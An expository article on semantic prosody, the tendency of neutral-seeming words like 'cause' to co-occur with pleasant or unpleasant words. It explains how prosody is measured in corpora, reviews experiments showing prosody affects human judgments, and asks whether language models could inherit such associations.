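# Semantic prosody in training corpora and the value judgments of language models

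## What is semantic prosody, and how could it reach a model's judgments?

Semantic prosody is the tendency of a word or phrase to occur alongside favourable or unfavourable words, whatever people think of the word itself. The usual example is the verb "cause". People who see the word alone rate it as neutral, with an average of 5.13 on a scale from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant). But in the Corpus of Global Web-Based English, which contains 1.9 billion words from 20 countries, the ten words that appear most often within four words after it are "problems", "death", "damage", "effect", "harm", "concern", "pain", "serious", "cancer" and "action". At least six of these are clearly bad and none is clearly good. The psychologists Hauser and Schwarz (2023), who compared the rating with the list, treat "cause" as a neutral word with negative prosody.

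Language models learn from large amounts of this kind of text. If "cause" mostly precedes harm in that text, a model might come to judge an outcome a little more harshly when it is described as "caused" rather than "produced", even if no author ever wrote that causing things is bad. Few studies have tested this directly. Most research on bias in models concerns stereotypes about groups of people or opinions that authors state openly.

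The vocabulary comes from corpus linguistics, which studies language by counting what occurs in large bodies of text. A corpus is any such body of text, including the text that developers collect to train a model. The node is the word under study, and its collocates are the words that appear near it more often than expected by chance. For example, "damage" is a collocate of "cause". Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant people rate a word when they see it alone.

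Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013), in *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*, collected the ratings behind the 5.13 from American residents recruited online. Each participant rated how each of about 350 words made them feel, working quickly and going by their first reaction. Most words received between 18 and 30 ratings. To convey the range, the lists opened with words from an older set of norms, including "jail" (1.91), "industry" (5.07) and "free" (8.25). The rating for "cause" is therefore close to that for "industry". However, participants saw the word without context, and some may have had the noun in mind, as in "a good cause", which would raise its rating.

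### Origin of the term

The British linguist John Sinclair noticed the phenomenon in 1987 while working on the evidence behind the COBUILD dictionary. He saw that the subjects of the phrasal verb "set in" generally "refer to unpleasant states of affairs", such as rot, decay, malaise and despair. According to *Semantic prosody for the 21st Century* (Louw and Chateau, 2010), Bill Louw first used the term "semantic prosody" in print in 1993 but credited it to Sinclair, who had used it in conversation in 1988.

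The term "prosody" comes from the study of speech, where it covers features such as stress or a sarcastic tone that extend over a stretch of sound rather than belonging to any single part of it (Oxford University Press, 2023). Neighbouring sounds also affect one another, and Louw applied a similar idea to meaning, in which a word picks up connotations from the words that habitually surround it. He was interested in irony, and in one of his examples a speaker calls the University of Zimbabwe's many links with British departments "symptomatic of" its high reputation. Because "symptomatic of" normally introduces something wrong, Louw concluded that the speaker really thought the university badly needed help.

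In 1995, Michael Stubbs studied "cause" in combinations such as "cause of the trouble" and "cause of death", and thought the word was changing. *Semantic preference and semantic prosody re-examined* (Bednarek, 2008) quotes a passage in which he placed "cause" near the stage where it would have negative connotations even out of context. The word had not reached that stage by 2012, when Warriner and colleagues gathered their ratings and its average was at the midpoint of the scale.

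### Valence, connotation and semantic preference

A word's valence and its prosody may agree. "Kill" is unpleasant in itself, and the things people write about killing (pests, enemies) are mostly unpleasant too. Hauser and Schwarz regard such words as unsuitable for experiments, since an effect could come from either source. The useful words are those whose valence and prosody differ. "Lack" has positive prosody because what people lack is usually something good, such as skills, power, resources or knowledge, but "He lacks skill" is still a criticism. In a rough count over 13,772 words, Hauser and Schwarz flagged 307, about 2 per cent, whose usual neighbouring words were clearly pleasant or unpleasant and clearly differed in rating from the word itself.

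Bad company does not make a word bad. "Alleviate", "heal" and "soothe" nearly always occur beside pain, suffering or something like them, and nobody takes them for unpleasant words. Bednarek adds "tackle", which goes with difficult problems and has, if anything, a favourable ring. These verbs name an action against the bad thing, while "cause" names the bringing about of it. A count of nearby words is blind to that difference. (Bednarek herself uses the terms differently: she calls the good or bad company "semantic preference" and keeps "prosody" for the attitude that a word conveys. Here "prosody" always means the company.)

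Connotation is the set of ideas that a word openly evokes. Ma, Pastells and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Prosody in Machine Translation*, give the example of "urchin", which suggests mischief because of what people know, or think they know, about where urchins live, what they do and how little money they have. Most speakers could explain this if asked, but few could say what usually follows "cause".

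Semantic preference, as Ma and colleagues use the term, is a topic or feature that a word's collocates share, regardless of whether they are good or bad. "Absolutely" tends to occur with words of extreme strength, and does so as readily with "delighted" and "splendid" as with "appalling" and "intolerable", so it has a strong semantic preference but no obvious prosody. The two can also coincide, as they do in "utterly". According to *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics* (2026), a study of English intensifiers, "utterly" once meant "to the outer extreme" but came to specialise in absence, failure and negation, which are mostly unwelcome, while "very" lost any preferred subject matter and now only marks degree.

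Some linguists use the term to mean more than a word's tendency to appear near words with good or bad meanings. Philip, in *Why prosodies aren't always present*, follows Sinclair in treating a prosody as the speaker's reason for choosing a phrase. On this view, the verb "brook" ("will brook no dissent") carries something like a threat from someone in authority. Researchers can most easily count prosodies in the narrower sense, which is also the sense that bears on whether models inherit good and bad associations.

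### Pretraining and post-training

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers and a procedure that uses them to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, developers run this procedure over a huge corpus, and an algorithm nudges the numbers so that the token that really came next receives a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the sum

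$$-\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$. The sum is small when the model gave high probability to what the authors in fact wrote. Nobody labels any word as good or bad in this process. But if "damage" follows "the decision caused" more often than "delight" does, a model that assigns the probabilities accordingly gets a better score, so there is steady pressure towards learning the company of "cause". The result of this stage is a base model. It continues text, and has no settled habit of answering questions.

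Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin by training it on sample conversations that contain good answers. Then they have it generate its own answers, get these scored by people, other models or automatic checks, and adjust the numbers so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers increasingly look to this stage for improvements in capability, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on an international scientific assessment of AI. Post-training adjusts the same numbers that pretraining set, so it could strengthen an association, weaken it, or leave it in place while changing what the assistant will say. Answers are scored on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and the refusal of dangerous requests. Few raters are likely to mark an answer down for the prosody of its verbs, so any change in prosody is more likely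 to be a side effect than a goal.

### Four links from corpus to verdict

The claim that semantic prosody becomes a disposition to judge things good or bad joins four claims together:

1. The pattern exists in the corpus. In the text that trains the model, a word that people rate neutral occurs mostly with good collocates, or mostly with bad ones.
2. The model's internal representations absorb the pattern.
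3. What the model has absorbed alters its judgments, so that it rates, chooses or recommends differently because that word was there and not a synonym.
4. The effect survives post-training and appears in the assistant that people use.

Each link needs its own evidence. Linguists have documented the pattern in the corpus well for general English, though it varies with the kind of text. In the academic part of a large American corpus, Louw and Chateau found that the ten nouns most strongly tied to "cause" were all unpleasant outcomes, with "damage", "death" and "disease" at the top of the list. In a much smaller collection of British students' science writing, the most common collocates were milder. "Error" and "problems" came first, but "change", "flow", "pressure" and "magnetic" also appeared. A training corpus mixes kinds of writing in its own proportions, so researchers need to check whether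 a prosody found in a linguist's corpus is weaker there.

A model may not absorb the pattern, even though the pretraining objective pushes it that way. Davies's *AI/LLM integration with the corpora from English-Corpora.org* reports more than a hundred tests of how well models such as ChatGPT and Gemini match real corpus data. The words and phrases the models generated matched the data poorly, but the models did very well at working with collocates, especially at using them to compare two words. A model that analyses collocates well may therefore still not follow the frequencies of the corpus in its own output.

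Ma and colleagues provide a rare study of semantic prosody itself. The most common passive marker in Mandarin, *bei*, tends to describe bad events, and 66 per cent of its uses in literary texts have negative collocates. English passives with "be" are mostly neutral. When asked to translate "I was praised by my teacher" into Chinese, Google Translate and ChatGPT 4 both used *bei*, even though being praised is pleasant. DeepL did not. The researchers then assembled 900 sentence pairs from published fiction. In 476 of them, a human translator had used *bei* for something unpleasant, and in the other 424 the translator had turned the English passive into an active sentence. After further training on most of these pairs, three open translation models (OPUS-MT, NLLB-600M and mBART50) all became more accurate in choosing when to use *bei*.

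So a model can produce fluent Chinese and still mishandle a prosody that is clear in Chinese text. The earlier errors do not prove that the models had failed to absorb the prosody, because a passive in the English source sentence encourages a passive in the translation, and that influence may have been stronger. The experiment also does not test value judgments, since choosing a grammatical construction is different from judging whether something is good.

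The step from representation to judgment is the least secure of the four. A model that predicts "damage" after "caused" is predicting English well, but its output is a value judgment only if it treats something as better or worse, as in a rating, a recommendation, or a choice between two candidates. People do seem to make this step. Hauser and Schwarz report that readers think worse of an invented medical outcome when a substance "causes" it than when it "produces" it. Models may not work the same way. The step cannot be automatic, because words like "alleviate" tend to appear near unpleasant words, and a model that judged a word only by the average pleasantness of its neighbours would rate relief as bad.

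If an assistant gives the same verdict for "caused" and "produced", the model may never have learned the difference in prosody, may have learned it without it affecting its judgments, or may have lost the effect in post-training. Researchers cannot tell which from the assistant's answers alone. They would need to run the same comparison on the base model, and ideally examine its internal representations as well.

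Semantic prosody is often called "hidden", which here means absent from explicit ratings and stated opinions. People seldom mention the associations of "cause" when asked what it means, and Louw held that prosodies are better recovered by computer from large corpora than by intuition. Lexicographers who work from corpora have noticed this one, though, and the Macmillan dictionary defines the verb as "to make something happen, usually something bad". A training corpus may well contain that entry, along with linguists' articles on the subject. A model could then report that "cause" has negative prosody without the word affecting its judgments. It could also rate "cause" as neutral and still judge a new drug or a politician's first term more harshly when the word appears in the sentence. Asking a model about the word is therefore a poor test. A better test is to change the word, keep the rest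 of the sentence fixed, and ask for a judgment about the drug or the politician.

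## How is semantic prosody measured in a corpus?

To test whether "caused" draws a harsher judgment than "produced", researchers first need to establish that the two verbs appear with different words, and how different those words are. In early studies of prosody, a linguist read examples and formed an impression. Later researchers added counts and ratings, which others can repeat, but the person counting still has to make several choices that can each change the result.

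### The node and its concordance

A researcher first chooses which word forms to count as the node. The verb "cause" has four forms (cause, causes, caused, causing), and a plain search for "cause" also returns the noun. Part-of-speech labels in a corpus distinguish the two, but the noun and the verb may then need separate counts. Bednarek reports a finding by Kieran O'Halloran that in newspapers "erupts" and "erupted" mostly go with human affairs, while "eruption" mostly goes with geology.

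A single word can also have two senses with different prosodies. Bednarek searched the British National Corpus, about 100 million words of British English, for "short-sighted" and sorted the results by hand into 55 literal and 71 metaphorical uses. She found "eyes", "glasses" and "steel-rimmed" near the literal uses, and "selfish", "narrow-minded", "stubborn" and "irresponsible" near the metaphorical ones. An automatic count of the words near all 126 uses would have combined the two senses.

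The next step is to read a concordance, which lists each occurrence of the node with a few words of context on either side. This can reveal patterns that ratings of single words would miss. Philip summarises John Sinclair's analysis of "the naked eye", which tends to appear with "can" or "could", "barely" and "rarely", and adjectives such as "small" and "faint". Sinclair concluded that people use the phrase to convey difficulty. Hardly any of those words are unpleasant, so their average rating would be near neutral.

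### Windows and association scores

To count collocates, the researcher sets a window: how many words before or after the node to include. Hauser and Schwarz used the four words after "cause", because the thing caused normally follows the verb. For "set in", the window has to cover the words before the verb, because subjects such as "rot" and "despair" come first. In "damage caused by the storm", a window to the right of "caused" includes "storm" but leaves out "damage". A wider window on both sides would include "damage", along with more words unrelated to the verb. Negation is also missed, since "caused no damage" adds to the count for "damage" just as "caused damage" does.

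Raw counts favour words that are common everywhere, so researchers compare the number of joint occurrences with the number that chance would produce. Take an invented corpus of 1,000,000 words in which "cause" occurs 1,000 times and "damage" 500 times. The four-word windows after "cause" contain 4,000 positions. "Damage" fills one position in every 2,000 across the corpus, so chance predicts 2 joint occurrences. Suppose the researcher finds 50. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio between what occurred and what independence predicts:

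$$\text{PMI}(n,c)=\log_2\frac{p(n,c)}{p(n)\,p(c)}=\log_2\frac{\text{observed}}{\text{expected}}=\log_2\frac{50}{2}=\log_2 25\approx 4.64$$

A PMI of 0 means that the words meet as often as chance predicts, and each further point means a doubling.

PMI goes wrong with rare words. Imagine a misspelling that occurs once in the whole corpus, and that happens to fall just after "cause". Chance predicts 0.004 joint occurrences, so its PMI is $\log_2 250$, or about 7.97, and it outranks "damage" on the strength of one typing error. Log-likelihood avoids this. The researcher sorts every position in the corpus into four groups (inside or outside the windows, filled by the collocate or by something else) and adds up

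$$G^2=2\sum_{i=1}^{4}O_i\ln\frac{O_i}{E_i},$$

where $O_i$ is the observed number in each group and $E_i$ the expected number. "Damage" now scores about 231 and the misspelling about 11.

PMI estimates how strongly two words attract each other, while log-likelihood measures how much evidence there is that they attract each other at all. In a corpus ten times larger with the same proportions, the PMI of "damage" would still be 4.64, but its log-likelihood would rise to about 2,310. A large log-likelihood can therefore accompany a modest effect. *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics* compares word frequencies across genres and finds that "very" is more common in practical prose than in poetry, with a log-likelihood of 104.5 and an effect size of 0.19. "Really" is twenty times as common in drama as in poetry, with a lower log-likelihood (79.0) but a larger effect size (0.41). It makes sense to report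 both kinds of measure and to set a minimum frequency. Bednarek, for example, ignored words that occur fewer than five times in the corpus.

A minimum frequency does not help when all of a word's occurrences come from one text. In the corpus of older books used in *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics*, one of the two adjectives that most often followed "deeply" was "pinnatifid", a botanical term for a leaf with deep divisions. All eight examples came from a single work by Darwin.

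### Rating the collocates

Once researchers have a list of collocates, they must decide which are positive and which are negative. For a long time linguists used their own judgment. Bednarek gives an example from Michael Stubbs, who counted "activists", "left-wing", "liberal" and "students" among the negative collocates of "intellectuals" because many people would take them that way. Many others would not, and a linguist who agreed with them would find a weaker negative prosody in the same data.

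Ratings from a large group of people take the decision out of the analyst's hands. If $f(n,c)$ is the number of times collocate $c$ occurs near node $n$, and $v(c)$ is the collocate's valence, the node's collocate valence is

$$\bar v(n)=\frac{\sum_c f(n,c)\,v(c)}{\sum_c f(n,c)}.$$

Suppose a node has three collocates that occur 50, 30 and 20 times and have valences of 2, 4 and 8. Their average valence, weighted by frequency, is $(100+120+160)/100=3.8$. This is 1.2 points below 5, the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 9, so the node has negative prosody. But a fifth of the collocate occurrences are very pleasant, and a node whose collocates were all mildly unpleasant could have the same average, so the spread is worth reporting too.

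An early attempt to replace the analyst's judgment came from Dilts and Newman (2006), in *A note on quantifying “good” and “bad” prosodies*. They used results from the 1950s, when the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues had people rate concepts on 76 pairs of opposite adjectives and worked out how closely each pair tracked good and bad. "Good–bad" itself has a weight of 1, "kind–cruel" 0.52 and "true–false" 0.50. Dilts and Newman scored a noun by the adjectives that come directly before it:

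$$\text{Prosody}(n)=\sum_i \text{weight}(a_i)\cdot\frac{p(a_i,n)}{p(a_i,n)+p(\bar a_i,n)}$$

Here $p(a,n)$ is the share of adjective $a$'s occurrences that come directly before the noun $n$. In each pair, $a_i$ is the adjective with the larger share and $\bar a_i$ is its opposite. The weight is negative if $a_i$ is the bad adjective.

Their worked example is "analogy", which scores −1.55. "False" contributes −0.46, "bad" −0.57 and "cruel" −0.52. The score can depend heavily on a few sentences. The British National Corpus contains eight analogies described as good and only two described as bad, but the good/bad pair still scores negative because "good" is more than five times as common as "bad" overall. "Cruel" contributes −0.52 because one analogy is described as cruel and none as kind.

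The most positive nouns in the corpus were "support" (7.64), "government" and "home". The most negative were "joke" (−3.26) and "grin", with "laughter" not far behind. Dilts and Newman acknowledged that this might seem odd. To see whether a wider count would give a similar result, they took all the adjectives that come before these three words, not just Osgood's, and compared the counts with chance. The adjectives before "laughter" included "hysterical", "raucous" and "mocking", and those before "joke" included "cruel", "practical", "sick" and "macabre". "Good joke" occurred 28 times, where chance predicted 68. Although laughter is pleasant, the adjectives used with the word in this corpus are less so. The negative nouns also included "head", "shoulder" and "leg", which are harder to explain.

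Researchers can now use a language model to classify collocates. In *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics*, Claude Opus received a one-line instruction to investigate English intensifiers, searched five million words of older books, and devised its own scheme for classifying the adjectives it found. It classed 80 per cent of the collocates of "utterly" as negative or as expressing an absence, and 68 per cent of those of "truly" as positive. For "very", the split was 44 per cent positive, 44 per cent neutral and 12 per cent negative. The 80 per cent figure depends on grouping "unknown" and "impossible" with "useless" and "hopeless". The method also risks circularity when used to study language models, because any slant in how the model evaluates words would affect both the measure of prosody and the behaviour that the measure is supposed to explain. Human ratings avoid this circularity but reflect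 the raters' own slant.

### Fourteen words of praise and blame

Computer scientists arrived at a similar measure from another direction. In the early 2000s Turney and Littman, in *Measuring Praise and Criticism*, wanted a program that could tell whether a word expresses approval or disapproval, for uses such as sorting product reviews. They chose seven words of praise (good, nice, excellent, positive, fortunate, correct, superior) and their seven opposites (bad, nasty, poor, negative, unfortunate, wrong, inferior). A word's score is its total association with the first set, $P$, minus its total association with the second, $N$:

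$$\text{SO}(w)=\sum_{p\in P}\text{PMI}(w,p)-\sum_{q\in N}\text{PMI}(w,q)$$

The counts came from the search engine AltaVista, which could find pages where two words occurred within ten words of each other. Its index held about 350 million English pages, or at least 100 billion words.

The method gave the right label for 82.8 per cent of 3,596 words that an existing dictionary labelled positive or negative. Accuracy rose to 95.5 per cent when the program skipped the half of the words with the weakest scores. Accuracy also depended heavily on the amount of text. It fell from 82.8 to 76.1 per cent with about two billion words from Canadian sites, and to 61.3 per cent with a collection of ten million words, not far above the 55 per cent from calling every word negative. Measurements of an uncommon word's prosody in a small corpus are therefore likely to be very noisy.

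Turney and Littman guessed the attitude a word expresses from the words that appear near it. Their success means that a word's attitude usually matches that of its neighbors, at least for words that clearly express an attitude. The test list contained no neutral words, so the results are not direct evidence about words like "cause". Mismatches between a word's attitude and that of its neighbors count as errors in their test, but these words are the most interesting ones for studying semantic prosody.

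Some methods still start from a few seed words. *A New Semisupervised Technique for Polarity Analysis using Masked Language Models* (2026) builds on a later version of the method, which scores every word in a corpus by comparing its contexts with those of the seed words. The best versions used word embeddings and led to the same conclusions as dictionaries compiled by hand. These older scores have meaning only relative to other words in the same model, so a gap between the score for "cause" in a news corpus and its score in a fiction corpus should not be read as a difference in prosody.

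### How many words have a prosody at odds with their valence?

Hauser and Schwarz selected their 307 words from 13,772 by combining two existing datasets, one with ratings of words and one with the average valence of each word's collocates. They kept a word if its collocate valence was at least 10 per cent of the scale above or below the midpoint and also differed from the word's own valence by at least 10 per cent of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 9, that is a little under one point. For example, a word with the rating of "cause" (5.13) and a hypothetical collocate valence of 3.8 would pass both tests.

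However, neither condition requires the word to be neutral. A word rated 8 whose collocates average 6 would qualify, even though its pleasantness is obvious. The number of neutral words with a marked prosody may therefore be smaller than 307. It could also be larger, because a word with positive collocates in one sense and negative collocates in another may average out as neutral, and because a list of single words leaves out phrases such as "set in" and "symptomatic of". Hauser and Schwarz speak only of "potential" prosody, and the 307 words are best treated as candidates to check against a concordance.

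### "Alleviate", "cure" and "lack"

Collocate valence is a poor guide to what speakers think of verbs like "alleviate", because the company of a verb and the event it describes can combine in four ways:

| Verb | Typical object | Company | Event described |
|---|---|---|---|
| cause | damage | bad | bad |
| alleviate, cure | pain, disease | bad | good |
| provide | help | good | good |
| lack | skill | good | bad |

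Counting collocates groups "cure" with "cause", because both occur with unfavorable words, and "lack" with "provide", because both occur with favorable ones. These groupings correctly describe which words occur together, but not whether the combinations are favorable. The linguist Alan Partington, whom Bednarek quotes, addressed this problem in a footnote about "relief" and "ease", which often occur with "debt", "pain" and "poverty". He wrote that if a word is in opposition to its collocates, the combination does not take on their value.

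Readers can apply Partington's rule easily, but it is hard to automate. A program could reverse the sign of the object's valence after verbs of removal or absence, but someone would first have to list those verbs, which requires already knowing much of what the measurement was meant to discover. Another approach is to score the whole message instead of the neighbouring words. Hauser and Schwarz describe a Twitter lexicon that scores each word by how often it appears in tweets with happy or sad emoticons, and "cause" appears far more often with the sad ones. An emoticon reflects how the writer feels about the whole situation, so "cured" might score more positively on this measure than on a count of its objects. But people also use sad emoticons when they write about illnesses that doctors have not cured yet, which could lower the word's score.

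The safest words for experiments are pairs such as "cause" and "produce", which both mean to bring something about but tend to occur with different words. "Alleviate" and "cause" are a riskier pair because their difference in meaning is enough to explain a difference in judgments.

### Prosody varies with the kind of text

O'Halloran found that "erupted" has a positive prosody in sports reports, where crowds erupt after a goal, and a negative one in hard news, where violence erupts in a city. Bednarek describes a similar split for "responsibility for". In the Bank of English, a large general corpus, the phrase occurs with bombings, murders and kidnappings, for which groups claim responsibility. In a corpus of business English, it occurs with budgets, products and decisions.

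An expression's prosody can differ between corpora partly because different senses dominate in each. In a talk hosted by CLaC, a research group at Coventry, Mathias Russnes compared "possession", "penalty" and "the edge of" in football reports with the same expressions in newspapers and fiction. He connected the differences in prosody to the senses that prevail in each. For example, a penalty in a match report is a kick at goal, which is welcome to the side that gets it, while elsewhere it is usually a punishment.

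A single figure for a mixed corpus is hard to interpret because a word's prosody can differ between kinds of text. Suppose "erupted" has a collocate valence of 7 in sport and 3 in hard news. A corpus with equal numbers of examples from each gives an average of 5, which suggests that the word is neutral, although it isn't neutral in either kind of text. If nine in ten examples come from hard news, the average is 3.4. A training corpus poses the same problem, so a researcher who wants to predict a model's behaviour would do better to measure prosody separately for each kind of text and then test the model with sentences of the same kind.

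### Does the prosody belong to the word or to its context?

Some linguists doubt that the counts reveal a property of the word. Whitsitt, in *A critique of the concept of semantic prosody* (2005), found at least three definitions in use and little discussion of how they differed. He also rejected Bill Louw's view that collocates "imbue" a word with meaning, giving "alleviate" as one counterexample.

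Partington's point about opposition answers that example, but it also implies that measuring which words occur near a word is not enough to show that the word carries any attitude into a new sentence. Bednarek makes the same objection to much of the field. She cites a description of Walt Whitman's "earthy voice" as "totally modern". Studies have found that "totally" mostly occurs with negative words, so on Louw's account the praise might sound ironic, but it does not. She concludes that a mismatch produces irony only when the preference is very strong, and not always then.

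The attitude a phrase expresses may not even be the writer's. Bednarek takes another example from Susan Hunston, in which a careers teacher tried to "condemn" a pupil called Elaine to a life of nursery nursing. "Condemn to" normally introduces something dreadful, but here it reflects how Elaine saw the prospect, and the writer need not have a low opinion of nursery nurses. A reader needs the rest of the sentence to work out whose view it is.

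Philip replies to Whitsitt that people have used "semantic prosody" for two different things. One is the set of good or bad associations that a word has for a speaker, which can vary from person to person and may not come up in every context. The other is prosody in Sinclair's sense, the function of a whole phrase, such as the informal invitation in "come back to my place", which is present every time the phrase is used. Hunston has also argued for keeping the two apart. The distinction would explain why linguists sometimes look for the second kind and find none, because in technical writing, for example, the words alone convey everything needed. Collocate valence is relevant only to the first kind, which is the less stable of the two.

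Stewart (2010), in *Semantic Prosody*, questioned the evidence that words absorb their prosodies over time. Linguists often give this explanation, but most of their corpora cover a single period and cannot show such a change. Russnes (2024), in *Semantic prosody, semantic transfer and semantic change*, used corpora from different periods, from early printed books to the British National Corpus, and found that changes in prosody coincided with the appearance of new senses. This is what one would expect if a word's long-standing collocates gradually alter its meaning, which Russnes considers a possible cause. But a new sense could also arise for some other reason and bring new collocates with it.

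## Does the company a word keeps affect people's judgments?

Critics of semantic prosody, including Whitsitt and Stewart, complained that nobody had tested whether the words that usually appear around a word affect how readers understand it in a new sentence. Hauser and Schwarz tested this with online participants in 2016, and *Meaning and the Situated Mind* (Hauser, 2017) describes their first experiments in full.

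### "Caused" and "produced"

Hauser and Schwarz chose nine verbs with a marked prosody, including "cause", "commit", "restore" and "lend", and paired each with a synonym that had none. They left out "gain" because dictionaries define it as obtaining something people want. Forty people then read sentences containing one verb from each pair and defined that verb. In every pair, the definitions of the two verbs were about equally neutral. Of the 21 people who read that a drug "causes" increased blood circulation, 19 agreed that "produces" could replace it, and all 19 who read "produces" accepted "causes".

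In the main test, participants read that ingestion of a substance "causes" or "produces" "endocrination of abdominal lipid tissue", and had to say whether the endocrination was good or bad. "Endocrination" is an invented word, so they had little besides the verb on which to base their answer. The table shows the results of this test and of later experiments on other judgments and other words.

| Words compared | Participants | What they judged | With the first word | With the second word |
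|---|---|---|---|---|
| causes / produces | 405 | endocrination | 72.9% bad | 48.5% bad |
| causes / produces | 391 | endocrination (repeat) | 61.4% bad | 47.9% bad |
| caused / produced | 601 | how families feel about a politician's legislation (1–7) | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| caused / produced | 601 | the politician's chance of re-election (1–7) | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| utterly / totally | 651 | a changed man (standardised ratings) | −0.10 | 0.11 |
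| lend / loan | 607 | a bank's slogan (1–5) | 3.21 | 2.99 |
| lend / loan | 607 | the warmth of the bank's service (1–5) | 3.52 | 3.35 |

All the differences are in the direction prosody predicts, but their sizes vary widely. The gap for endocrination fell from 24.4 percentage points to 13.5 when Hauser and Schwarz repeated the experiment. Both experiments had about 400 people, so the average of the two gaps, about 19 points, is a reasonable estimate.

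In the repeat, other participants read about outcomes they could already judge. Nearly everyone called gall bladder infections bad, whether the substance "caused" them (99.5 per cent) or "produced" them (99.0 per cent). Almost nobody called the shrinking of cancerous tumours bad (3.0 and 0.5 per cent respectively). Opinion was so lopsided that the verb could make little difference, but the result suggests that prosody matters most when readers know little else.

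The largest effect came from a sentence about a politician whose legislation "caused" or "produced" additional work for middle-class families. "Additional work" can mean jobs or chores, and Hauser expected readers to think of new jobs when they saw "produced" and of bureaucratic demands when they saw "caused". Readers may therefore have used the verb to decide what had happened, and then judged that event sensibly. The verb would still have influenced their judgment, but by changing what they thought had happened rather than by making the same event seem slightly more unpleasant. Hauser had no direct evidence on why the effect was so large, but suspected that the words used with each verb differ especially widely in talk about job creation.

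Effects were smaller in the experiments with other words. Hauser and Schwarz told participants that Daniel's siblings had found him an "utterly" or a "totally" changed man on his return, and combined ratings of his warmth, his competence and whether the change was good. The combined ratings for the two words differed by 0.21, about a fifth of the standard deviation of a single rating. In another experiment, a bank's slogan was either "we lend more than money" or "we loan more than money", and the choice of verb changed opinions of the bank by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. In a third, single heterosexual women viewed men's Tinder profiles. They showed more romantic interest when a profile contained words with positive prosody than when it contained neutral synonyms, and less when the words had negative prosody. Hauser has since written with J. G. Hillman about the phrase "utterly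 content", and according to their paper's title, prosody affects "nuanced inferences beyond just valence".

### Prosody or a difference in meaning?

"Cause" and "produce" may not be perfect synonyms. People tend to produce things on purpose but often cause them by accident. If most people mean well, an outcome that someone produced is probably better than one that someone caused, and readers could infer this without relying on prosody.

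Hauser and Schwarz tested this explanation by asking 184 people to complete sentences such as "The workers caused …" and then rate their own endings from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). Participants saw produced outcomes as more intentional than caused ones, with averages of 5.85 and 4.66 out of 7. If intention alone explained the difference between the verbs, people with bad intentions should produce worse things than they cause. But the endings for terrorists, arsonists and other villains were less negative after "produced" (2.4 on average) than after "caused" (1.7). The gap was much larger for neutral people and companies (5.3 and 2.8) and small for aid workers and similar groups (5.6 and 5.1). The difference between the verbs remained after the researchers adjusted for how intentional each outcome seemed.

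This makes intention an unlikely explanation, but "produce" also differs from "cause" in that it can mean "manufacture". Its most common objects in a large American corpus include electricity, goods, weapons and films. Someone who reads "A company produced …" will naturally think of a product, and most products are harmless or useful. Completing a sentence is also closer to predicting the next word than to making a judgment.

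A further experiment used all nine pairs, which helps to show that the result is not peculiar to "produce". A hundred people completed the same sentence openings with each verb and its synonym. Seven pairs showed a significant difference in the expected direction. The exceptions were "lack", compared with "do not have", and "arouse", compared with "evoke". Hauser suggests that the unpleasantness of lacking something cancelled out the effect of the positive words that usually accompany "lack", and that "arouse" may be too rare for readers to have learned its prosody. Both explanations are plausible, but he proposed them after seeing the results.

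The verb "cause" tends to occur with words for bad things. *Using the Anna Karenina Principle to explain why cause favors negative-sentiment complements* (Glass, 2023) traces this pattern to an asymmetry in the inferences that go with the verb. The principle, named after the novel's first line about happy and unhappy families, is that a success usually needs many things to go right, while a single fault can be enough for a failure. On that reasoning, it is easier to pick out one thing as the cause of a disaster than as the cause of a triumph. The pattern would then follow from the verb's meaning, and a reader who expects something bad after "caused" might be responding to that meaning rather than to memories of "damage" and "death".

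### The causal embedding hypothesis

Patterns in text often resemble people's automatic associations. Names of flowers tend to occur near pleasant words and names of insects near unpleasant ones, for instance, and people also associate flowers with pleasant things more quickly. According to the causal embedding hypothesis, the patterns in language do more than reflect such associations: they help to create or strengthen them. ("Embedding" here refers to the company in which words are embedded.)

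Flowers are a poor test of the hypothesis because most people openly prefer them to insects, and that preference could shape both what people write and how quickly they react. The word "cause" is a better test because hardly anyone has an opinion for or against causing things. If people still react to the word as though it were unpleasant, an openly held opinion is unlikely to be the reason.

In 2022 Hauser and Schwarz looked for such reactions with an evaluative priming task. A computer shows a word for a fifth of a second, then a second item, and the participant presses a key to sort the second item as positive or negative. People sort "happiness" faster after "love" than after "hate", so their speed indicates how they react to the first word.

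The researchers used eight verbs with ratings near neutral. "Gain", "guarantee", "restore" and "provide" tend to appear with positive words, and their collocates have an average valence of 6.10 on the nine-point scale. "Cause", "commit", "ease" and "peddle" tend to appear with negative words, and their collocates average 3.90. The verbs' word embeddings showed the same pattern. Eight control verbs had similar ratings but no marked tendency to appear with positive or negative words.

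In the first experiment, 78 students sorted nouns such as "sunshine" and "greed". They sorted positive nouns faster after the verbs with good company and negative nouns faster after the verbs with bad company, by about a third of a standard deviation. None of the nouns commonly occurred with any of the verbs, so familiar phrases cannot explain the result. The second experiment replaced the nouns with pictures, such as kittens and smiling people or snakes and crying children. Among 89 students, the differences were larger, at 0.56 and 0.72 standard deviations. Openly pleasant and unpleasant verbs, such as "comfort" and "hate", had effects of 0.71 and 0.77.

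Eight verbs are a small basis for a claim about language in general. The statistical tests assess whether the results would hold for other students, but not for other verbs. The choice of verbs is also questionable. The same researchers had earlier rejected "gain" as positive by definition, and many speakers hear disapproval in "peddle".

The claim that the verbs are neutral is also uncertain. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.11), but with only four verbs in each group, the gap had to be about 1.7 standard deviations to reach significance. The statistic Hauser and Schwarz report implies a gap of about 1.3 standard deviations, so the ratings were far from equal. For example, "restore" is rated 5.9 and "cause" 5.1.

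The control verbs address much of this objection. They had the same ratings as the prosodic verbs but did not speed up matching answers, so the ratings alone cannot account for the effect. But in the first experiment, students unexpectedly sorted positive nouns faster after the more *negative* control verbs. The difference was 0.38 standard deviations, slightly more than either effect of prosody in that experiment, which suggests that the quirks of a few verbs can produce differences of this size. The second experiment is more convincing because the effect of prosody grew and the unexpected difference disappeared.

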